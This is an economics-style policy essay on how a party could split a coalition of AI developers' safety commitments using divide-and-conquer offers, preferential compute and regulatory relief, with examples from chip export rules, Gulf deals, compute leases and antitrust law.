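*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) applies this reasoning to a monopolist that asks its customers to sign agreements not to buy from anyone else. In the paper's example, a rival needs at least 15 of the 100 customers to produce efficiently, so the monopolist can keep the rival out with 86 signatures. A customer who thinks the others will sign expects no rival to appear, so it loses nothing by signing too. If it thinks the others will refuse, it should also refuse.

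Rasmusen and colleagues were answering an older argument, associated with the economists Aaron Director and Edward Levi, that exclusive contracts could never be worth their cost to a monopolist. The monopolist would have to compensate each customer for losing access to competitive prices, and that loss is larger than the monopolist's gain. They agree that this is true if a rival can survive with a single customer, because each customer can then guarantee competition by refusing to sign. Similarly, if a safety commitment binds as long as one member keeps it, each developer can preserve it by refusing to break it.

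The monopolist can also approach its customers one at a time, in public. In another of the paper's examples, it needs 90 signatures out of 100, monopoly pricing costs each customer 14, and the monopolist gains 10 per customer. Paying 90 customers in full would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 it stands to gain. But suppose it has already paid 70 of them 14 each, for a total of 980. The 20 signatures it still needs would cost at most 280, and success would bring in 300 from the 30 customers who have not signed. Everyone can see that it would pay the 280 if necessary, so the next ten customers cannot stop it by refusing. They sign for nothing, and so do the rest.

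In this version, the monopolist spends 980 and its customers lose 1,400. If we follow the paper's proof back to the first customer, the monopolist doesn't have to pay anyone. It can tolerate ten refusals, and even after nine it could still profitably buy the signatures it needed, so no early customer can block it.

Segal and Michael Whinston later corrected parts of this analysis. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) replied that their two main conclusions survived: exclusionary contracts normally cost too much to be profitable, but they can be both profitable and harmful under limited conditions. One condition is that firms need a minimum scale to operate. The equivalent for a safety commitment is a minimum number of members.

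#### Approaching the developers one at a time

The sequential method works on A, B and C without a pivotal clause. Suppose the commitment holds only if two of them stay, breaking it is worth more than 62 to the divider, and the divider makes one public offer to A, then one to B, then one to C.

1. If A refuses, the divider will pay B and C 31 each. A cannot save the commitment, so it leaves for 1.
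2. If B then refuses, the divider will pay C 31. B cannot save the commitment either, and also leaves for 1.
3. The commitment is dead. The divider has paid 2, and C gets nothing.

If the break is worth only 50 to the divider, it won't pay 62 to buy both B and C. A can then save the commitment by refusing, so the divider has to pay A 31. B still leaves for 1, because the divider would pay C 31 if B refused, and the total is 32. So what the divider pays depends on how badly the members think it wants the break, and it may pay less if it seems determined.

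Many safety commitments would weaken gradually as members leave, rather than collapse when membership falls below a threshold. Suppose staying is worth 100 to each member when there are three, 85 when there are two and 70 when there is one, and a developer that leaves always gets 70. The divider must then offer benefits worth 31 to the first developer to leave, 16 to the second and 1 to the third. These benefits total 48, while the members together lose 90 from the break, before counting the benefits.

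Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Contracts and Externalities*, find a similar pattern even when agents coordinate well. In their model, an agent's alternative to signing gets better as more agents remain free. If the principal can approach each agent only once, it first makes good offers to several agents at the same time, then approaches the rest one by one with much lower offers, close to the worst alternative any agent could face. If it can return to agents who refused, they can sometimes hold out for a while, but they always give in eventually.

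### How far the assumptions hold

#### Public and private offers

Low plain offers work best if members can see what the others have been offered. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019) shows that a buyer who makes secret offers and wants to be certain of winning has to fully compensate the smallest sufficient number of members. This is because each member suspects that the buyer has approached only as many people as necessary, which would make their own vote decisive.

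Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2016), in *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers*, similarly find that divide-and-conquer offers of exclusive contracts, which pay some buyers well to weaken the position of the rest, fail if buyers cannot see one another's terms. This result depends on how a buyer interprets an unexpected offer. A buyer with passive beliefs still assumes that the others received the offers it had expected them to receive. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, extend the finding to technology adoption, labour relations and settlement negotiations.

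Secrecy does not protect against Dal Bó's pivotal offers, because B gains by leaving whatever A and C do and so needs to know only its own offer. But the divider must be able to see who left, because that determines what it owes. A divider that relies on low plain offers would want to publicise them, since a discount on computing time might not be visible to everyone in the way a change in the law is.

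#### Talk among the members

A, B and C could promise one another to stay. Under the pivotal offers, each would still gain 1 by breaking its word, so Dal Bó finds that talk alone does not help. They would need binding contracts, or dealings that continue after this decision. Dal Bó's model has only a one-time vote, so it does not include the possibility that they restore the commitment later.

Talking helps members more against plain offers, because they can agree that no more than one of them will take the money. Even then, a divider may be able to pay less than full compensation. Louis-Sidois and Musolff assume that members coordinate on the outcome they like best. In one of their examples, two of three members must vote yes for a proposal to pass. Each member would lose between 0 and 1 if it passed, with every value equally likely, and only that member knows the exact amount.

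If the buyer approaches only two of the three members, both know that the proposal needs their vote. To be certain of success, the buyer has to offer each of them 1, a total of 2. If the buyer makes a public offer to all three, each is less likely to be decisive, and any offer above 8/27 removes every outcome in which some members vote no. The total is then just over 8/9, less than half as much, although the buyer pays an extra member. For the same reason, they find that a larger committee is not necessarily more expensive to buy.

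They illustrate this with the union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who tampered with a jury in 1962. According to a former associate, Hoffa tried to reach as many jurors as possible, made little effort to hide it, and offered small rewards. One juror considered it enough to be promised support for his promotion. A single case can't confirm the model, but it shows that someone has used this approach in practice.

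The saving arises because members don't know how much the others stand to lose. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) present this uncertainty as their model's main innovation. AI developers know a good deal about one another's products and finances, but probably less about how seriously each board takes the danger.

#### Reputation and staff

In the worked example, a developer that leaves loses only the commitment itself. A real company might also lose employees, customers or political goodwill, even if the commitment was going to collapse anyway. The 1,171 employees who asked the US government to support pacing tools are one sign that some staff would object to leaving.

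Dal Bó adds a loss of this kind to his model, for committee members who are criticized for their own vote whatever the committee decides. Suppose each developer that leaves loses 10 in resignations and lost trust. The divider now has to offer 11 for an ordinary departure and 41 for a pivotal one. All three developers still leave, but the divider pays 33 instead of 3. Its total payment rises by 3 for every extra 1 of personal loss, until that loss reaches 60. Beyond that, it is cheaper to buy two developers with plain offers.

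The near-zero prices therefore depend on there being little penalty for leaving. In this example, a modest penalty raises the total payment elevenfold to 33, which is still much less than the 90 that the members lose from the collapse. The penalty can also be low, or leaving can even bring a net benefit, if investors or officials reward a company for moving faster. Dal Bó points out that a government can win over a legislator's voters by paying for projects in their district, so that they no longer punish the legislator for voting with the government. A divider could try the same with a developer's employees or customers.

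### Comparing the possible targets

Members of a real coalition are not equal, so the divider also has to decide whom to approach. The estimates below of the benefit each member would require, and of the damage its defection would do, are inferences from the incentives.

| Target | Likely price | Damage if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Technical leader | High under a common speed limit, lower under a cap on capability | Large, because it can raise the danger at once and its rivals have a strong reason to follow |
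| Laggard | Low under a common speed limit, higher under a cap on capability | Small at first, unless the commitment counts every member equally |
| Compute-poor developer | Low if the divider can supply chips | Limited by its computing power, which the payment may increase |
| Chip supplier | Low if restraint reduces its sales | Small if it only makes a pledge, large if the others rely on it for enforcement |
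| State | High and difficult to express in money | Very large, because it can release every developer under its law |

A common speed limit keeps the developers in roughly their current order, which helps the leader and hurts the laggard. The leader would therefore want a large payment to give it up. Under a cap on capability, the leader reaches the cap first and has to wait while the laggard catches up. A divider should therefore check what the commitment restricts before assuming that the leader would want a large payment to abandon it.

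Safety suffers most when the leader leaves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, the danger depends on the more advanced firm. But a rule that only counts members gives a laggard's departure the same legal effect. If the commitment lapses when any one member leaves, the divider can target whichever member will leave for the smallest benefit, however far behind it is. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors avoids part of this problem because only competitors with highly capable models count.

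A **compute-poor developer** may keep a limit on training runs mainly because it lacks the chips for a larger run. It would gain little by leaving the commitment unless it could get more. An offer of chips gives it a stronger reason to leave, and makes it able to do more damage afterwards, but only once the chips arrive. A cash offer might have the same effect, but not if chips are scarce.

A **chip supplier** earns more when developers train larger models, so it may need little persuasion to abandon a slowdown. Nvidia signed the White House Accord, but none of the four duties requires it to refuse a sale, and its departure would not make anyone else's models more dangerous. A supplier's departure would matter much more if the commitment depended on suppliers to withhold chips from developers that left. It would then reduce the penalty for leaving, which would lower every other member's reservation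 price.

Persuading a **state** to break the commitment would involve its military security, trade and domestic politics. Few private companies could offer enough in these areas, so the party trying to split the commitment is likely to be another state. A government's departure can also lead companies that would have preferred to stay bound to abandon the commitment, because each now has to worry about domestic rivals that the law no longer restrains.

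A divider that needs several members must also decide in what order to approach them. In *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, Chan gives each agent a weight, which roughly measures how strongly everyone's choices affect it, and finds that the principal should start with the agent with the lowest weight. The first agent must be willing to accept even if nobody else does, so the principal should choose one that needs little compensation. An agent with more at stake comes later, when earlier departures have reduced the compensation it needs. A laggard that cares little about the commitment would be a natural first choice.

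Muenster and Reisinger (2026) look instead at agents who negotiate their terms and differ in bargaining strength. If each agreement hurts the other agents, as each departure from the commitment does here, the principal prefers to negotiate with the stronger agent first. The two findings can conflict when a technical leader bargains hard and also has a lot to lose. Chan's order suits a divider that can set its terms and refuse to negotiate, as a government might with a published licensing rule. If the leader can negotiate, the divider may do better to settle with it first.

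## Offering chips and computing power

Chips can affect a developer's choice differently from cash. In the first example, B's extra chips were worth $3 billion whether it stayed or left, so the government had to make them conditional on leaving. But if the commitment caps the size of training runs, B can't use extra chips for a larger run while it stays. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chips are worth $3 billion to B outside the commitment but only $0.5 billion inside it, where B can use them only to serve existing customers. If B gets the chips unconditionally, staying is worth $10.5 billion and leaving is worth $11 billion, so B leaves. A supplier could therefore split a commitment without intending to.

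### Who can grant preferential compute

Preferential compute means getting chips, computing time or export licences sooner or on better terms than others do. Several kinds of supplier can provide it, and their offers differ in speed, reversibility and exclusivity.

| Benefit | How soon it arrives | Can the giver withdraw it? | Can the giver keep it from other members? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chip maker's allocation | Months, plus installation | Future deliveries only | Yes, since each chip goes to one buyer |
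| A cloud firm's reserved capacity or credit | Weeks, if the machines are already running | Yes, within the contract | Yes |
| A government's export licence | Permission within days, chips later | Yes, by letting it expire or changing the rule | Yes, if the licence names its recipients |
| Time on a public computer | As soon as the machine has free time | Yes, by ending the allocation | Yes, unless the law requires equal access |
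| Land and power | Often years | Hard once a site is running | Partly, since rivals can build elsewhere |

**Chip makers** choose whose orders to fill first. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reportedly told investors that he wanted 200,000 accelerators (chips built for AI work) from Huawei and received 16,000. The figures come from a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed (Tom's Hardware, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). A maker with a long queue also loses little by serving customers in a different order. In November 2026, the investment bank Jefferies estimated that new US rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that the backlog of orders would keep the rules from affecting total revenue, according to The Vanguard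 USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

Cloud firms can provide computing power faster because their machines are already running. A credit is like cash that B can spend at only one firm, so it helps only if that firm has spare capacity.

**Governments** can grant or withdraw permission within days. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, filed the new rules on remote access to chips on 16 November, and they took effect three days later (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). They require a licence when a data centre anywhere provides a large amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters in China. This can include chips that a foreign data centre installed earlier, if it later starts serving such a customer (National Law Review, *BIS Targets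 Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A government can therefore restrict the use of chips that it no longer physically controls.

Export licences matter to American developers mainly when they build abroad. A July 2026 US rule lets eight American companies, including OpenAI and xAI, take advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates without a licence, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). A government could use such a list to favour one developer over another.

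A state that owns a large **public computer** can grant time on it without buying anything, although the researchers who already use it would get less. **Land and power** take longer to provide. Large data centres can take years to build, partly because utilities struggle to supply enough electricity (Tom's Hardware, *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*). Many developers now arrange their own supply. *How AI is powered* (2026), from the campaign group Better Data Center Project, counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas generation dedicated to data centres. A state that could not offer one of these projects a grid connection could still help by granting a permit quickly.

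### The cost of 100,000 accelerators

A rough price for an offer is the number of accelerators, times the hourly rent, times the 8,760 hours in a year. At $3 an hour:

100,000 × $3 × 8,760 = about $2.6 billion a year

The answer depends heavily on the chip and on the kind of price. All the chips below are Nvidia's.

| Chip and price, autumn 2026 | Per hour | 100,000 for a year |
|---|---|---|
| H100, index of actual transactions | $2.74 | $2.4 billion |
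| H100, median advertised price | $3.53 | $3.1 billion |
| H100, reserved in advance from Amazon | $5.97 | $5.2 billion |
| B200, implied price | $9.52 | $8.3 billion |
| B300, implied price | $10.85 | $9.5 billion |

The first two prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and Amazon's comes from the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). The B200 and B300 prices are for 28 November and come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

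Three dollars is therefore a fair price for an H100. But the H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which is two generations behind its newest chips, and a leading developer would probably want something newer. Offering B200s or B300s, from the generation in between, would cost more than three times as much.

These prices also come from much smaller rentals. A divider that wanted 100,000 accelerators at once might get a discount or push the price up by taking so much of the supply. If it already owns the accelerators, its cost is the rent it could have earned from them.

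By May 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* (2026). Anthropic also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, to rent a single data centre, according to Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). A year's use of 100,000 H100s at the transaction price would be worth about 8% of that revenue and 16% of that rent. For the same number of B300s, the shares are about 32% and 63%. The shares of revenue will have fallen since May because Anthropic was growing so quickly. The H100 offer looks too small to change the strategy of a company this size on price alone, but the B300 offer would still be hard to ignore.

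### Why access can be worth more than its price

A chip's market price reflects what it is worth to a buyer that can get one. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that in early 2026 on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of chip, and customers who had some would not give it up even after prices rose. The price of a one-year H100 contract had risen almost 40% in five months, from $1.70 an hour to $2.35. Prices kept rising, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, put the increase since January at 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200.

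Suppose 100,000 H100s would cost B $2.4 billion in rent and bring in $5.4 billion of extra revenue (an invented figure). If B can rent them anywhere at that price, an offer to supply them at the same price is worth nothing to B. If the market has sold out, the same offer is worth $3 billion, as much as the benefit that made B leave in the first example. B still pays the full rent, so the supplier provides this benefit at no cost to itself.

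Anthropic's experience shows where the extra revenue might come from. The company had planned for tenfold growth in 2026 but was on course for 80-fold growth. It did not have enough computing power to serve its customers, so it limited how much they could use its Claude models, particularly at busy times. When it announced the SpaceX lease, it doubled the limits on its coding tool for paying users and removed some of the peak-hour restrictions. Getting capacity quickly helps a developer in that position keep customers who might otherwise switch to a rival.

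The rent suggests that Anthropic paid for speed. It comes to a little under $7.80 an hour for each of the site's roughly 220,000 processors. Before October, the cloud firm Nebius charged $7.15 an hour for a B200 and $3.85 for an H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). A bulk lease should cost less than Nebius's on-demand prices, especially for a site that mixes different kinds of chip. But the lease may include services that these prices leave out, so the size of any premium is uncertain.

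This extra value lasts only as long as the shortage. If B could rent the same chips elsewhere six months later, a promise to keep supplying them would no longer keep B in the deal.

### G42 and the Gulf agreements

In the closest real cases to such an offer, companies and states switched suppliers or geopolitical blocs to get compute, but none of these cases involved leaving a safety pledge. They are useful mainly as evidence of what people will give up for chips and how much they then receive.

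G42, an AI company backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates, gave up the most. In 2024 it got rid of its Huawei equipment and its stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that year and has a minority stake and a board seat. CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies* (2026) reports the divestment and the investment, but not whether one was a formal condition of the other.

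The investment did not immediately bring chips. The United States had prohibited large exports of AI chips to the Gulf, fearing that they would end up in China. In 2025 it authorised the UAE and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 chips each, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). Then, on 10 July 2026, it let G42 and its cloud division, Core42, buy advanced chips without a licence. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), cites the UAE's military cooperation, its investment in the United States and its controls on sensitive technology as justification. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

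G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep this access if they do not become US companies by 6 April 2027. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* notes that their approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so the US government can withdraw the benefit by doing nothing. The rule does not define "become U.S. companies". Export-control experts interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) had never seen such a requirement and did not know whether to take it seriously. In September, Bloomberg reported that G42 had discussed selling a majority stake to American companies. June Park, a political economist quoted by EnterpriseAM, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the current status rather than restructure the company.

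G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers in 2024, and two years later it faced a possible demand to give up its nationality. By then it had less bargaining power, because it could no longer easily turn to Huawei. A developer that breaks with its coalition to get chips could weaken its bargaining position in the same way. Whether it can trust the supplier not to demand further concessions is a separate problem.

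Delivery is also incomplete. G42 is planning a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. On 26 October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts as expected to start operating that year.

Saudi Arabia's state-owned company Humain announced a plan with Nvidia in May 2025 for up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years, which would need several hundred thousand chips. The US authorised a fraction of that that year. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) reports that by early September 2026 Humain was serving customers with systems from both Nvidia and its competitor AMD. In October it extended the Nvidia deal by 84 megawatts, of which 50 are for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Neither TelecomTV nor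 The Wall Street Journal mentions a Saudi concession comparable to G42's.

The two countries' advantage over their neighbours has since shrunk. On 23 November, the United States announced that it had approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, including up to 200,000 for data centres owned by American companies. A benefit given to one state or developer stops being selective once the same government extends it to others.

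### H200 sales to China

The American government allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a Hopper chip, to China, but the Chinese government blocked most of the sales. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse such exports with case-by-case review.

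The conditions were strict. An exporter had to certify that the sales would not delay any order from a US customer, and it could ship no more than half as many chips to China and Macau as it had shipped for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples, and the buyer had to screen its own customers. The US Treasury also took 25% of each sale through a tariff on the chips as they passed through the country.

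The rule on delays put Chinese buyers at the back of the queue by law, so they got access but no priority. Through the tariff, the US government earned money from the benefit it granted. None of the conditions required Chinese companies to stop buying Chinese chips.

By mid-May, Washington had cleared about ten companies. Beijing responded with its own approval process, and the first meaningful deliveries to mainland China came only around August, when ByteDance and Tencent received roughly 10,000 chips each. Tom's Hardware reports that their American licences were understood to allow up to 100,000 each. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were later held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

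Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Kress announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The halt may not last, since Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, resigned as chief executive that month but has since returned to the job.

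A target's government may refuse a divider's offer even if the target wants it. For example, Beijing let in far fewer chips than Chinese internet companies had ordered, because it was encouraging them to use domestic processors.

### Compute rented between rivals

The SpaceX lease is the largest of these cases of one AI developer supplying another. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built for xAI's Grok models, and get 300 megawatts within a month. SpaceX could spare Colossus 1 because it had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres and the chips did not match. It had moved Grok's training to a newer site, Colossus 2. Anthropic said it would use Colossus 1 mainly to serve customers.

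Losing the site would force Anthropic to ration its products again or find the same capacity elsewhere. The Indian Express' *Anthropic turns to Elon Musk-owned SpaceX for AI compute* reported that Elon Musk said when he announced the deal that he would remove any customer whose AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Musk and Amodei both signed the White House Accord, so one signatory now controls part of another's supply of computing power. Musk could use this control to punish Anthropic for either leaving a safety commitment or staying in one.

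SpaceX depends on its tenants too. It rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google, and by November the two leases brought in more than half of its income, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Ending Anthropic's lease would put $15 billion a year at risk, although in a shortage SpaceX might soon find another tenant.

The leases may also change what SpaceX wants from a commitment. A company that earns most of its money by leasing computing power to other developers would, like a chip supplier, lose revenue if a slowdown reduced their demand. For now the effect is probably small, because Anthropic uses Colossus 1 to run existing models, and a limit on training would leave that demand largely intact.

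### Whether the offer strengthens a future competitor

Supplying compute to a rival risks making it stronger. Anthropic can use Colossus 1 to win customers SpaceX wants for Grok. Members of both parties in Washington have objected that Nvidia's sales help Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware notes that even a cluster of 10,000 H200s is comparable to those used for GPT-4-generation models, though American labs now run systems of more than 100,000 chips.

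One reply is that the supplier can withhold its best chips. The United States never allowed Nvidia to sell China its Blackwell chips (the generation of the B200 and B300) or the newer Rubin chips. But this protection depends on enforcement, and The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes research suggesting that Chinese developers had trained leading models on Blackwell chips.

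Supporters of the H200 sales also argued that a ban would help Chinese chip makers by leaving them the whole market. Officials in Washington came to think that limited sales could slow China's progress towards independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary in charge of export controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". There is little evidence for this argument so far, because Beijing also saw the risk of dependence and restricted imports. The sales were therefore too small to test whether a larger supply would have held back Chinese chips.

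SpaceX's simpler defence is that it rented out a site it was struggling to use. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, thinks the leases probably reflect a real shortage of compute and a real advantage in building data centres, as well as a wish to improve SpaceX's accounts before it went public. If Anthropic would have found the capacity elsewhere, SpaceX gave its rival little and gained a large income. In a severe shortage, though, Anthropic might not have found it for months, and the delay could have helped Grok.

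This problem is worse for a divider trying to break a safety commitment. It can protect itself by renting compute instead of selling it, or by offering older chips or a site better suited to serving customers than to training. But such compute is also less useful for the large training runs that a cap forbids, so it gives B less reason to leave. Newer chips suited to training would be a stronger inducement, but they would also do more to help B overtake the divider.

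## Offering relief from regulation

Regulatory relief releases a company from a legal duty or penalty, or makes the duty easier to meet. A government that gives chips to B has to buy them or take them from someone else, but it can often grant an exemption by signing a document. B's private rivals, A and C, could pay B what the exemption is worth, but they can't approve its products or promise that its executives won't be prosecuted.

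Relief still has drawbacks. If the rule prevented accidents, exempting B brings some of them back, and B's competitors will ask for the same exemption. Relief is also worth only as much as the burden it removes, so a company that expects nobody to enforce a rule will give up little to escape it.

A government can create the burden that it offers to relieve. Suppose a new rule costs every developer $3 billion, and the government exempts any developer that abandons the commitment. The government calls this relief, but it has the same effect on B as the threat of a $3 billion loss in the first example. B leaves the commitment and ends up poorer than before.

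The main forms of relief differ in how easily a government can reserve them for one company.

| Form of relief | What the company gains | Can the government favour one company? |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | A duty no longer applies to it | Yes, if the law allows individual waivers |
| Lighter supervision | Fewer inspections and requests for information | Easily, because officials choose where to look |
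| Faster approval | Earlier sales or construction | Easily, by moving its application up the queue |
| Protection from state law | One national rule replaces several state rules | Rarely, since it usually covers the whole industry |
| Immunity from prosecution | No fine or prison sentence for past conduct | Very easily, by promising it to whoever confesses first |

### Leniency for the first cartel member to confess

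Economists have studied immunity most closely, because competition authorities use it to break up price cartels. The US Justice Department has had a leniency policy since 1978, but at first prosecutors had wide discretion and few companies applied. In August 1993 the department made immunity automatic for the first company to report a cartel before an investigation began. It also extended immunity to cooperating employees and allowed some companies to qualify after an investigation had started.

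Suppose firms A, B and C are fixing prices. In this invented example, each expects another $3 billion in profit from the cartel, a convicted firm pays a $12 billion fine, and investigators have a 10% chance of uncovering the cartel on their own. A conviction also ends the profits.

1. Without leniency, confessing costs B 12. Staying silent is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 12 = 1.5, so B says nothing.
2. With leniency, B pays no fine if it confesses first. It loses the cartel's profits and ends up with 0. If B is sure that A and C will stay silent, silence is still better.
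3. If A or C confesses first, B pays 12. Once B thinks there is more than about an 11% chance of this, it does better to confess.
4. A and C can make the same calculation, and B knows it, which gives B more reason to doubt them.
5. If an investigation raises the chance of conviction above 20%, B confesses even if it trusts the others completely.

The government gives up B's fine of 12 and collects 24 from A and C. Without a confession, it could expect to collect only 3.6 in total from all three. This works only if leniency is scarce, because B would lose nothing by waiting if late confessors also escaped their fines.

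Nathan Miller tested the US programme in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009). Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so he used the timing of prosecutors' discoveries. If leniency helps prosecutors detect cartels, discoveries should jump soon after it begins. If it also discourages firms from forming cartels, discoveries should later fall below their original level, because fewer cartels are left to find.

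Miller applied this test to every cartel case the Justice Department brought from 1985 to 2005 and found both the rise and the later fall. He then fitted a model in which industries move between competing and colluding, and estimated that leniency had cut the rate of cartel formation by 59% and raised the rate of detection by 62%. These estimates depend on the model and on the assumption that nothing else changed enforcement much around 1993. The policy took effect nationwide on the same day, so there was no comparison group.

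In a laboratory experiment for *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Maria Bigoni and three co-authors had pairs of participants set prices as competing sellers over repeated rounds. Participants could discuss prices, which exposed them to a fine, and either could report the other. Some groups faced no antitrust rules, some faced only fines, some could also get leniency, and some could earn a reward for reporting.

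Fines alone reduced the number of cartels but raised prices in those that formed. Prices rose partly because participants reported partners who had undercut them, even though they were then fined too. Leniency deterred more cartels, but the ones that survived were more stable. Prices fell only when informers were rewarded, in which case participants reported cartels systematically.

### How far leniency applies to a safety pledge

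A government could create a similar race to be first by offering relief only to the first developer to leave a pledge. Each member's fear that another would take the offer would then partly substitute for a larger inducement. But Bigoni and her co-authors' result also suggests a risk for anyone trying to split a pledge this way, since the members that stay together may be the ones that trust each other most.

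The rest of the comparison with cartels depends on the pledge being illegal. A cartel member that confesses escapes a punishment it already faces and gives prosecutors evidence they lack. A developer that has openly joined a lawful safety pledge has no offence to confess, and everyone knows who the other members are. To get it to leave, the government would have to offer it something new or threaten the members that stay. But if a pledge to slow down breaks antitrust law, its members face penalties that a settlement could reduce.

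### The EU code of practice

The European Union has used regulatory relief to get companies to make a commitment. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The AI Act binds developers that supply these models in the EU whether or not they sign the code, but signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply.

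The Commission promised signatories of the code less paperwork and more legal certainty. For the first year, it would treat a signatory that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. It must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Companies that refused to sign would have to prove compliance by other means and could expect more requests for information.

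OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others signed the code. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. If he meant it, Meta expected the code to reduce legal certainty, which was the main benefit on offer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an over-reach. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Because companies could sign individual chapters, xAI committed to the one about catastrophic risk, which it might have refused if it had been required to sign the whole code.

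Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The first-year tolerance for signatories has ended, which makes signing less attractive, but the legal certainty from signing is worth more now that the Commission can punish mistakes.

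Its value is still modest for a large developer. For a company with revenue of $30 billion, the largest fine would be $900 million, so reducing the chance of that fine by ten percentage points would be worth about $90 million. Losing access to the European market would cost far more, so protection against a withdrawal order is probably worth more than protection against fines.

### Federal money and state AI laws

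President Trump tried to use federal funding to weaken a different set of safety rules. On 11 December 2025, he signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. He told the Commerce Department to identify these laws and the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. States with such laws would lose access to part of a $42 billion federal broadband programme, and agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.

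Canceling a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so an executive order can't do it. Congress had shown little interest in overriding state AI laws, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a moratorium on them from a budget bill.

Despite the order, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. The Act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Hochul had negotiated a version closer to California's law, but companies had been lobbying for changes well before the order. California's law on frontier models took effect as planned on 1 January 2026, as did an Illinois law against discriminatory uses of AI in employment. All three legislatures had passed these laws before the order, so the cases provide little evidence about whether it discouraged new bills elsewhere.

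Losing an expected grant is a threat to a state rather than a benefit. If the order succeeded, developers A, B and C would all get relief from state law, so that relief would give none of them a special reason to leave a shared commitment.

### Why an agreed slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts condemn price fixing, market division and plain limits on output "per se", meaning without examining their effects. They judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

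An agreement to slow the development of competing models could count as a limit on output, and the choice of legal test could decide the case. According to Holland & Knight, a promise between competitors to slow down together looks like an output restriction, while a promise to fund safety research together looks much safer legally if each company sets its own timetable.

One of the precedents the firm cites, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), is a particular problem for pacing. The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the claim that competition itself was too dangerous, and said that even under the rule of reason, courts consider effects on competition rather than the public interest in general. Supporters of pacing make a similar argument when they say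 that competition makes companies take risks with other people's safety. They might answer that customers want verified safety and that an agreement improves the product, but this supports common tests better than a common limit on pace.

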